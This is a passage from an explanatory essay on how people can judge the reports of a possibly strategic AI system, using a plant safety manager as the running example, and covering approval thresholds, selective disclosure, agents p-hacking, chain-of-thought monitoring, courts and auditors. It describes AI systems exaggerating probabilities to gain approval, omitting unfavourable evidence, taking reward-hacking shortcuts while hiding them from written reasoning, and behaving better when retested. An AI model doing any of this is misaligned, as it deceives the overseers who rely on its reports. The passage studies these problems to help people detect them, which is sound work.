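| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

With the higher bar, the manager approves exactly the claims she would approve if she saw the true probabilities. The system still exaggerates, but only about claims she wants to approve anyway.

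The overseer can't get the same result by making approval more gradual. If she approved claims at random with a probability equal to the report, the system would add the same 0.02 to almost every report, which she could easily subtract. But she would approve about a third of the claims with a true chance of 0.3 and reject some of the best ones. To sort claims sharply, she needs a rule that rewards exaggeration near the approval threshold, so her best rule makes the reports inaccurate.

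The rule can raise the probability of approval gradually, as long as the rise is steep enough. In this example, the probability could rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at 0.8, and the rule would still sort every claim correctly. If the rise started at 0.6 instead, the system would report 0.68 for a claim with a true chance of 0.58, and she would approve it 40% of the time.

### What the overseer must know to set the bar

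The manager needs to know her own break-even point, the scoring rule and the ratio γ/β. If the ratio is really 0.09, the system will overstate a claim's chance of being good by as much as 0.3, and a bar at 0.8 will admit claims with a true chance of 0.5. If it is really 0.01, the system will overstate the chance by no more than 0.1, and the same bar will reject useful claims with a true chance between 0.6 and 0.7. She does not need to know how many of the system's claims are good, though that base rate matters a great deal when she interprets an ordinary flag.

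The bar depends just as much on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, the same break-even point and ratio of 0.04 give a bar of about 0.73. A manager who left it at 0.8 would reject claims with a true chance between 0.6 and roughly 0.68.

The ratio is the hardest of these to determine. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that when a learned reward model scores both accuracy and permission to act during training, the ratio is the relative weight it gives them, which a developer can choose. The plant did not train its system, and even the supplier may not know the weights precisely. Lovén and Tarkoma's model also covers only a single interaction, with one probability and an outcome of success or failure, and it leaves out the reputation that drives the Confidence Game.

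Past results can reveal exaggeration, but only slowly when the exaggeration is small. The number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting one of 0.05 takes about 16 times as many outcomes as detecting one of 0.2. When a system does not react to the manager's rules, she can read its "90%" as 72% if that is what its record shows. But if she responds to exaggeration by moving the bar, a strategic system will change its reports, so a correction based on reports made under the old bar may be wrong under the new one.

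Whether the exaggeration does harm depends on who else uses the number. If the manager uses it only to grant or refuse permission and then discards it, a report of 0.8 for a claim with a true chance of 0.65 does her no harm. If she passes it to an insurer that sets a premium, or to an engineer who decides which alarm to visit first, they will act on a probability that is too high. Averaging several systems' reports does not help if they all exaggerate in the same direction.

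In principle, a reviewer could get the system to report its numbers honestly by charging it exactly what approval is worth to it each time she approves a claim. The system would then have no reason to exaggerate, although she would approve the same claims as before. It is unclear how she could charge an AI system whose training has already fixed what it values.

Raising the bar stops working when the system puts too much weight on approval. Suppose the break-even point is 0.6 and γ/β is 0.25, so that the system will overstate a probability by up to 0.5. The bar would have to be at 1.1, but a probability can't exceed 1. The largest ratio that any bar can handle with this break-even point is 0.16, the square of the distance from 0.6 to 1. At a ratio of 0.25, the manager could approve only reports of 100%, and only a random 64% of those. The lower chance of approval would deter the system from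 exaggerating claims below 0.6, but she would also refuse 36% of the claims worth approving.

Sobel's adviser has waited through every routine question for the one about the shutdown, and he probably values that answer far more than any score he could lose. If the manager thinks her system may be in the same position, she should check the claim itself, or split the decision into smaller steps so that no single approval is worth so much to the system.

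## How a strategic system can exploit its sources

If the manager checks a claim herself, she'll probably start with the sources the system cites. Suppose it reports that alarm 12 is reliable and cites the logs of three tests that the alarm passed. The logs are real, unaltered and relevant, they support the claim, and the system did use them. But alarm 12 also failed nine other tests, and the system left out those logs, so the manager can't discover the failures by checking the three logs it cited.

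A strategic system therefore has little need to forge anything. A signature check might catch a forged log, but an omission leaves nothing in the report to check. If the manager discovers the nine failures, the omission may still look innocent, because every summary leaves things out.

### Why hiding evidence can fail

Economists have found conditions under which hiding evidence doesn't work. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. The buyer knows that he wants to sell as much as possible.

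Suppose a system wants to sell the plant a new alarm and has its test score, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the manager treated an unreported score as average, she would assume a 3. A system with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to report it, so silence would mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A system with a 3 would then report it too. Silence would now mean a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so a system with a 2 would also report. Only a system with a 1 has nothing to gain by reporting, so the manager can infer its score from its silence.

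Milgrom proves that the salesman always ends up disclosing everything relevant if the buyer responds sensibly to whatever he reports. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman, who published on warranties and disclosure the same year, with essentially the same argument. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarizes their result as "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation".

The manager has to know what the system is trying to make her believe before she can decide how to interpret a missing test. If its aim is to sell alarms, she should assume that any missing test of the old ones went well. She should assume the test went badly if the aim is to avoid annoying her with bad news. When nobody knows an AI system's aims, she can't tell which to assume.

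### When the overseer doesn't know what the system has

Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He shows that if the buyer can take in only a few of the observations, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported.

Suppose the system has 20 test scores, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the manager has time for three. If the system shows her the best three, they will typically be about 95, 90 and 86. If she knows there are 17 more, she can assume they lie between 0 and 86, with an average of about 43, and she will correctly estimate the overall average at 50. If she thinks the three scores are the only ones, she will estimate it at 90.

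Dye (1985) asks in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the company's future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders don't know whether the manager has the information, so a manager who withholds bad news can appear to have no news.

The same uncertainty lets an AI system hide a low score. Suppose 75% of systems have a test score for the alarm, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the rest have none. A system can prove its score but can't prove that it has none. In equilibrium, systems report scores above 33 and hide the others. Half of the silent systems have no score, and their alarms would average 50 if tested. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The manager's best estimate for a silent system is therefore 33, so a system with a score of 20 gains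 by saying nothing.

If 99% of systems had a score, they could hide only scores below about 9. The manager can therefore reduce what a system hides by finding out what evidence the system should have. A test schedule showing that alarm 12 had twelve tests this year would make it very hard for the system to cite only three.

An AI system that has searched 40,000 files overnight is in a much stronger position than Milgrom's salesman. The manager doesn't know what it found, and she couldn't read it all even if she did. The system can also create new evidence by analyzing the same data differently.

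### Twenty analyses of nothing

Suppose the manager asks whether a new maintenance contractor has reduced alarm failures. In fact the contractor has made no difference. The system runs 20 analyses, using different wings, alarm models and months, and each has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one apparent finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

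The system then reports only that the oldest alarms in the east wing have failed less often since the contractor took over. This finding passes every source check because the logs are genuine, the calculation is correct, and an engineer who repeats it will get the same answer.

Analyses of the same logs usually overlap, which makes the chance of a false finding lower than 64%. But the system could easily run 200 analyses instead of 20.

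Suppose there was a 20% chance that the contractor had helped, and that each analysis would detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. If the system had run only one analysis, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, which raises the probability from 20% to 80%. With 20 analyses, at least one positive result is almost certain if the effect is real and 64% likely if it isn't. The ratio is then only about 1.6, and the probability rises to 28%. A manager who sees one positive result and doesn't know about the other 19 analyses would still put the probability at 80%.

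### How readily agents do this

AI agents will select results this way when someone asks for an interesting one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time. A single analysis chosen in advance would have produced one about 5% of the time. The request encouraged them, but managers and researchers make similar requests every day.

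Users can push an agent further by asking it to justify a choice they have already made. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), an agent helped staff run experiments comparing versions of a product. In several sessions, it recommended removing data from unfavorable days. One user had asked whether there were "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date".

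An agent may favor a particular result even when no one asks for it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data but opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

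After the first round, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results. The gap between their results widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Two agents found almost the same negative association. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence, while the other decided that differences between countries were probably distorting it and added controls.

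An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined (78%). These reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper would give them, and the human experts often disagreed with one another. But they were checking each analysis for major errors, and that check can miss an agent that ran a hundred analyses and -picked a sound one because of its result.

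Not every agent responds so strongly. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both changes could be due to chance. That share covers all the estimates from a run, so it may not reveal when a system misleads people by choosing one estimate without changing the rest.

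### A complete log or a plan fixed in advance

If the manager had a log of all 20 analyses, she would see that one found an effect and 19 did not. Chance alone would produce one on average, while a real effect should have appeared in about 16. The log would also let her check whether the system has reported everything, which Milgrom's result requires. She wouldn't have to read every analysis, since a count of how many found an effect and how many didn't would reveal the problem.

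She could also ask for stronger evidence from each analysis. If each has only a 0.25% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding in 20 analyses is back to about 5%. But this correction works only if she knows the true number of analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes apply such corrections themselves, but that this doesn't solve the problem because the agents choose which analyses to count after seeing the data.

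When nobody kept a log, it may be possible to reconstruct the selection by running the agent again. Miao and colleagues have agents sample many plausible analyses and then calculate how unusual the reported result is among them. Of the results that human teams had reported on immigration, 13.5% were among the most extreme 5%, so the teams had apparently favored striking results. (The comparison depends on the AI agents trying the kinds of analysis that people would.)

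Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent on random parts of the data. They compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favorable with how often it chooses that analysis overall. The ratio is

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis | favorable result) / P(agent chooses the analysis).

If λ is 1, the result didn't affect the agent's choice to report it. If λ is 2, accounting for that choice doubles the chance of noise producing the result, for example from 3% to 6%. With data on immigration and welfare, one agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. In simulations, correcting for λ brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%.

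The method requires an agent that behaves consistently and reports accurately which analysis it ran. It is reasonable to expect this of an agent that is merely biased toward significant results. But a strategic system might detect a rerun and behave better during it, as it might with any other test.

Even a complete log of analyses can fail to show that a system chose its analysis after looking at the data. A system might plot the failures by wing, see that the east wing looks promising, and analyze only that wing. The log would list one analysis, although the system had effectively compared all the wings by looking at the plot. Fixing the analysis plan before the system sees the data prevents this. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that people could otherwise make after seeing results, including the model version, the number of runs, the outcome measure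 and the rule for excluding data.

The difficulty is making sure the plan came first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model immediately and repeatedly, so a researcher could find a result and then write the plan. The title suggests committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. The plant's manager can do something similar with data by letting the system search the old logs freely, picking its best finding, and testing that finding on next quarter's logs. If the contractor makes no difference, the search has a 64% chance of producing a false finding, which then has a 5% chance of surviving the new test, so the combined chance is about 3%. She has to wait three months, which is fine for judging a contractor but too long for checking an alarm that may be dead today.

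### Several documents with one origin

A manager who distrusts a single log may ask for corroboration. The system replies with a maintenance register entry, the contractor's monthly report and a safety bulletin, all of which record that alarm 12 passed its test. But the contractor copied the register, and the bulletin summarized the contractor's report, so the second and third documents add no evidence, just as AI systems add none when they copy one another. If the technician who made the register entry tested alarm 21 by mistake, all three documents are wrong.

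The manager should therefore count origins rather than documents. She can ask how each author knew that the alarm had passed, and look for oddities the documents share, such as the same misspelled name or wrong serial number. Signed metadata may help her find the earliest version. A later document still counts as separate evidence if its author personally tested the alarm.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but a program that looks for identical text will miss a paraphrase. *ProvenAI* started with 973,367 passages for answering questions and deleted 464,067, nearly half, because their titles and text matched others. The share of duplicates on the web may be quite different, because this research dataset reuses passages for different questions.

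A person who wanted ten apparently separate accounts of one event once had to write them or pay someone to, but an AI model can now produce them in a minute, each with a different style and emphasis. Even if all ten are accurate, rewordings of one technician's note about a test make the test look much better documented than it was. A strategic system that can search the web doesn't have to write the paraphrases itself, because the web is already full of such pages and it can cite the ones that support its claim.

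### Documents consulted and documents that mattered

A list of everything the system read would expose many omissions, but it wouldn't show which documents shaped the answer. *ProvenAI* tries to identify them by removing one document at a time and rerunning the system. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how much the answer's wording and list of citations changed. This complements the planting test described earlier, which adds words to a document rather than removing it.

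In the paper's worked example, a small model was given ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents, so an ordinary citation check would have found nothing wrong. But when the researchers removed documents one by one, seven that the model had not cited counted as influential, while one of the two it had cited did not.

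The example is weaker than it sounds. *ProvenAI* sets its threshold relative to the ten documents, at their median score or higher, and the ten scores averaged 0.97. Even the lowest must therefore have been at least 0.7, so removing the cited document with "weak" influence still changed the output a great deal. The scores may be this high because the small model rewrites its whole answer whenever anything changes, rather than because almost every document mattered. The researchers also switched off these tests for their full set of 7,405 questions, because ten documents require eleven runs per question.

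Removing one document at a time can also miss the influence of sources that share an origin. If two documents contain the same fact, the system can still find it after the manager removes either one, so neither seems to matter. The manager would have to remove both together to see their effect.

The gap between what the system reads and what influences it still matters. Someone who can't forge a log might be able to affect which files the system retrieves, and *ProvenAI* warns that uncited files could then shape the conclusion. At the plant, a supplier's brochure might lead the system to judge the supplier's alarms more leniently, even though the report cites only test logs. To check, the manager could remove the brochure and ask again several times. If the verdict on the alarm consistently changes, and not just the wording, the brochure influenced it.

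### Written reasoning as a source

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Training can change what a model writes there without improving what it does. A chain of thought may therefore be unreliable provenance, even when it seems to show the overseer which evidence the system considered and why it reached its conclusion.

A small Google training run, which was not part of any production model, demonstrated this. The run penalized the model for shortcuts (reward hacking), meaning ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended, but by mistake the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the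 model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts really rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model was behaving much better.

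Reasoning that mentions no shortcut also became weaker evidence of honest work. If the model had a 20% chance of taking a shortcut and never mentions one it didn't take, then reading reasoning with no shortcut in it lowers that probability to 2.7% at the early rate of omission, but only to 8.3% at the later rate.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google does not deliberately penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why.

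The run does not show whether the model meant to hide anything. Training makes penalized text less likely, so the model could have stopped mentioning shortcuts without recognizing that someone was reading. It could also have learned that mentioning them was penalized and left them out for that reason. The percentages would be the same in both cases. The difference hardly matters for the overseer's immediate purpose, because the reasoning has become less informative either way.

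Intent matters more for predicting what the model will do next. To investigate intent, Anthropic asks what a model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, and how its behavior changed in similar runs. Anthropic treats the model's written reasoning with caution. *Why do models task game* reports an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to take shortcuts depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. That is better evidence of strategy than silence, because a mere habit would not depend on those beliefs. Google's figures do not include such a comparison.

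Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring models as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies but expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports similar evidence from its own tests of models before release. Overseers may not notice the change in time. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but the test that measures this didn't exist when Google released the model.

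The plant manager can still learn something from her system's reasoning, especially when it reports a problem. If the system writes "I could not find the other nine logs", she knows to look for them. If it writes that it read all twelve logs and they support its conclusion, she should check that claim against an execution log the system can't edit, then open the nine logs it didn't cite.

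## What courts, auditors and intelligence analysts require

The nine logs that the safety manager's system didn't cite are in her own plant, so she can open them. A judge usually sees only what the parties bring to court. If a worker hurt in a fire sues the company, his lawyer might offer the AI system's report that alarm 12 had failed, and the company's lawyer would try to exclude it. The judge then has to decide what the worker's lawyer must show before the jury can hear it. Auditors and intelligence analysts also have to evaluate evidence they did not produce, and their professions have adopted quite different rules for it.

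### Authenticity and reliability in US courts

US federal courts ask separately whether evidence is authentic and whether it is reliable. The worker's printout is authentic if the plant's system really produced it, even if the system was wrong about the alarm. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) describes a draft rule for each question. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the rules of evidence. Rule 901(c), on authenticity, would cover items that one side suspects are deepfakes. Rule 707, on reliability, would cover output that everyone agrees came from AI. Neither rule is in force.

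Authenticity is normally easy to establish. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. The existing Rule 702 sets a stricter standard for expert testimony. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert used reliable methods and applied them properly.

An engineer who relies on AI in her testimony already has to satisfy Rule 702's standards for experts. But a party could instead call a technician who "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how the system works, or submit the output with a written certificate and no witness. Rule 702 does not clearly apply in either case, so the Committee wrote Rule 707 to keep parties from avoiding the standards this way.

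Rule 901(b)(9), an existing rule on authenticity, requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". This wording resembles a test of reliability, but the rule requires much weaker proof than Rule 702, so satisfying it would not be enough under the draft of Rule 707. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing 901(b)(9).

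### Rule 707, clause by clause

The Committee redrafted Rule 707 in May 2026 after a period of public comment. Clause (a) applies when a party offers a product of AI without an expert witness and the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The second condition excludes much computer output. At the May meeting, the federal defender Nicole Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. In her view, a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in the copy, the result is an opinion and a court should treat it as one. By the same reasoning, the rule would probably not cover alarm 12's test log but would cover the system's opinion that the alarm would have failed in a fire.

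The proponent of such an opinion would have to establish four things:

| The evidence must | What the worker's lawyer might need to show |
|---|---|
| Help the judge or jury | Jurors could not work out the alarm's condition from the logs themselves |
| Rest on sufficient facts or data | The system had all twelve of the alarm's test logs, not a favorable three |
| Come from reliable principles and methods | The system's way of reading logs usually gives the right answer |
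| Reflect a reliable application to the case | The system read these particular logs properly |

The second and fourth requirements largely concern provenance, while a track record matters mainly for the third. A party with excellent evidence of one kind could therefore still fail for lack of the other.

A Committee Note explaining the rule lists what judges would usually consider. They would look at whether the training data represent the people or things in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have tested the system. They would also ask what records the system keeps or deletes, whether someone else could reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opposing party has had access to the system and enough information about how it works.

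Deciding which cases are "sufficiently similar" is the reference-class problem again, and the Note offers no method for solving it. The company's lawyer could say that the plant's system does well on alarms in general but badly on the oldest model. The worker's lawyer could answer that the system was right about both of the old alarms in the east wing. A judge would have to decide which comparison is fair, probably with help from experts on both sides.

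Clause (c) requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has time to prepare. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the Committee, suggested an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary.

Clause (d) exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, a practice called judicial notice. Courts already do this with distances from Google Maps. The exemption matters more now that the Committee has dropped an earlier one for "simple scientific instruments", which commenters had found vague. The Department of Justice objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect established technologies from the new rule. Roth expects a transition period before courts agree on which technologies qualify.

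Clause (e) takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. The version published for comment used the phrase "machine-generated evidence", which most commenters thought too broad. The statutory definition is narrower, but it still seems broad enough to include some fairly ordinary software. The Department of Justice uses a different definition, and the Committee wants technical experts to help refine the one in clause (e).

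### Can validation tests replace an expert?

Clause (b) was the hardest to agree on, and the Committee considered three versions. The first would always require an expert to establish reliability before the judge admitted the evidence. The third would also require an expert at trial, whom the other side could cross-examine, and this would make Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the second, under which the proponent "ordinarily" has to provide an expert but the judge may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The Note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low rate of error.

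Some commenters thought an expert should always be necessary, because without one there might be nobody who could say whether a validation study tested the right thing. Others thought this too strict, because unbiased tests can show that a system is reliable even if no one can explain how it works. They added that a future system might validate itself, which would make the requirement outdated. This second argument is weaker than the first if self-validation means that a system grades its own answers.

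The dispute resembles the one between Goldman's reliabilism and its critics, but the draft does not really allow a party to rely on a track record alone. Even in exceptional circumstances, the judge must find that the system had sufficient data and that its methods worked properly in this case. A study of 1,000 other logs can't show that the system received all twelve logs for alarm 12, so the worker's lawyer would still need some evidence about what went into the report.

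The Note is stricter about systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. In most such cases, the judge should find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this by showing "through an expert" how the system's developers trained it, and by establishing a low error rate with evidence such as validation studies. Similar language in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) omits "through an expert." Because the Note includes those words, it is unclear whether a party with superb tests but no expert could ever succeed with an unexplained system. A party relying on Khosrowi and Finn's imaginary AlphaPot would be in that position if its developers were unavailable.

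A "low rate of error" can also mislead a judge who hears only that figure. The plant's system made 55 mistakes on the 1,000 logs that engineers checked, so a lawyer could truthfully call it 94.5% accurate, even though a third of its flags were false alarms.

The draft would let the worker's lawyer present the report to the jury without an expert, even if he brings one to the pretrial hearing. The Note acknowledges that this makes the report harder to challenge. The company could offer contrary studies or its own expert, or show that the system had contradicted itself. The judge should also consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether a party can meaningfully test such evidence at trial with no sponsoring expert to cross-examine.

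The company could run the AI system on hundreds of altered logs and see when its answer changes, which it could not do with a human witness. This test might reveal more than an hour of cross-examination, but only if the company's experts can use the same version of the system. So the draft Note's attention to access, including research licenses for independent evaluators, may matter as much as whether an expert appears in court.

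### Treating AI output as hearsay

The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin has instead proposed treating AI statements as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies. If a neighbor told the worker that alarm 12 was broken, the worker usually can't repeat this in court to prove that it was. The neighbor has to testify, so that the company's lawyer can ask how he knew.

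The analogy with hearsay has some force. An AI report is also an assertion by something that does not testify in court, and jurors can't observe how it responds to questions. But under the present rules only a person can make a hearsay statement, so courts would have to extend the concept, or the Committee would have to rewrite it, to cover AI reports.

The Committee thinks hearsay rules are a poor fit for AI output because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That could also be a reason to exclude AI output, since the lack of cross-examination is what makes human hearsay objectionable. But a party with a human source can call that person to testify, while a party with an AI report would have to rely on an exception to the rule. Many of the exceptions depend on human psychology. Courts may admit what someone blurted out in shock, for example,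 or a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. Neither reason clearly applies to software. A hearsay rule might therefore exclude output from a well-tested system and admit output from a poor one because it happened to fit an exception, unless someone wrote new exceptions based on reliability. Those would probably look much like Rule 707.

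### When one side suspects a deepfake

Draft Rule 901(c) has two steps. A party who thinks generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. Calling a video a deepfake is not enough. If the party succeeds, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

At present, a witness who recognizes the people in a video can usually authenticate it. Under the draft's second step, that testimony would ordinarily not be enough once the other side had made its case, because a good fake would fool the witness too. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the Committee's proposals, described a case in the Eastern District of Virginia in which a court accepted a witness's testimony despite a credible claim that the video was fake. The draft would have required more. It would also have changed the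 result in a New York case, where an appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake. A dissenting judge in that case objected that the party offering a video now had to disprove fakery every time.

Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could make the initial showing if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there may be signs other than the image itself. He has since proposed a list of eight, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, and gaps in the record of who held the item, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa counts at most two that concern what someone can see or hear. Almost all the others concern where the file came from or what other evidence shows, so provenance would decide many of these disputes.

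The first step may be easier to pass than it sounds. Furman suggested that a criminal defendant might pass it with a sworn statement that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would have to find the statement sufficient. If judges usually accepted such statements, the government might need an expert for many genuine videos.

There is little evidence yet of how often the problem arises. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges in 2026, and only 15 of the 931 who responded had encountered a deepfake challenge. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge described a person who had pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by fabricating audiovisual evidence that led to somebody else's indictment. Brinsa found that the case against the indicted person had ended without a ruling on authenticity, and that nobody has established whether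 the fabricator used AI.

### From public comment to the October 2026 meeting

The Committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, in a shorter version that applied Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence. It held two hearings in January 2026. The agenda for its May meeting mentions more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). According to the minutes, of the 59 that arrived by the deadline, 3 supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

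Some opponents thought Rule 707 was unnecessary. In testimony collected in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) packet for the first hearing, they argued that parties were unlikely to offer AI output without an expert because doing so would be risky. Others feared that the rule would make the practice more common. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) applauded the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Some lawyers may read a rule on how to introduce AI output without an expert as an invitation to do so. The redraft's presumption in favor of an expert seems partly intended to address this concern.

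The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. Federal defenders told the Committee that they were already seeing such output in criminal cases. The Department of Justice said it would prefer no Rule 707 because judges can already demand experts when they need them. Federal defenders and the Department both regularly take part in criminal cases, where prosecutors would often offer the evidence, so neither is a neutral observer of how common the problem is.

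In May the Committee decided not to advance Rule 707. The changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, and members first wanted to hear from technical experts and practicing lawyers about both draft rules. Federal rulemaking is slow. Even if the Committee had published Rule 901(c) that summer, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

The Committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told a panel on deepfakes that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Both have worked on watermarks or signed metadata, so they know the subject well, but their companies may benefit if courts come to rely on such labels.

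This testimony did not settle whether the courts need new rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of concerns about burdens on litigators, the speed of technical change and the definition of AI. If they shelve it, the plant's lawyers could still ask a judge to apply Rule 702 to the system's report, but no rule would require the judge to do so.

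By contrast, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the text is expected in November 2026.

### What auditors accept

Financial auditors can't wait for a rule about AI, because they have to sign an opinion on a company's accounts every year. They apply general standards that have long linked the reliability of evidence to its source. In the United States, the main one is Auditing Standard 1105 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of listed companies. Under this standard, an auditor needs enough evidence, and the evidence must be relevant and reliable.

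Under the standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company or when the auditor obtains it directly. Original documents are also generally more reliable than copies. Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, such as having a second person check each entry. International Standard on Auditing 500, which many other countries use, gives similar guidance but notes exceptions, such as an outside source who knows little about the subject.

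These rankings are based on the source of the evidence, but the PCAOB standard also requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company itself produced, or to test the company's controls over them. Neither standard has a separate grade for AI output, so the same requirement applies to a list that the company's AI system generates.

Suppose the plant's accounts include an estimate of what it will cost to replace failed alarms, based on the system's list of failures. To test accuracy, the auditor picks alarms from the list and has someone confirm that they are dead. To test completeness, she picks alarms from the plant's walls, finds out which are dead, and looks for those on the list. The second test can expose a system that reports only convenient failures, even if the auditor doesn't know why it would do so.

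An auditor who tests controls is relying on the process. If an engineer reviews a random sample of the system's reports each month and records every mistake, the auditor can check that the reviews happen and use their results. But she can't rely only on asking the company whether its AI works well, because under the PCAOB standard, asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control is effective. An answer from the company's chatbot surely deserves no more weight than one from its staff.

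The PCAOB has also amended its standard for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. When a company gives the auditor electronic information that it received from someone else, such as a bank file, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. She must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls meant to prevent changes. If an AI tool reformats the bank's file before she sees it, the fact that the file came from the bank gives her little assurance that it is reliable.

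Auditors have been less strict about their own tools. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on AI in audits along with a review of six large firms. The review found that the firms generally did not measure how automated tools affected audit quality. They could document what a tool did on a particular audit (its provenance) but had little evidence of whether audits with the tool were better (its track record).

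### Two grades for one intelligence report

Intelligence analysts often can't test the information or question its source. Many of them use the Admiralty scale, which British naval intelligence developed around the time of the Second World War and which NATO later adopted. It gives each report a letter for its source and a number for the information:

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
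| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

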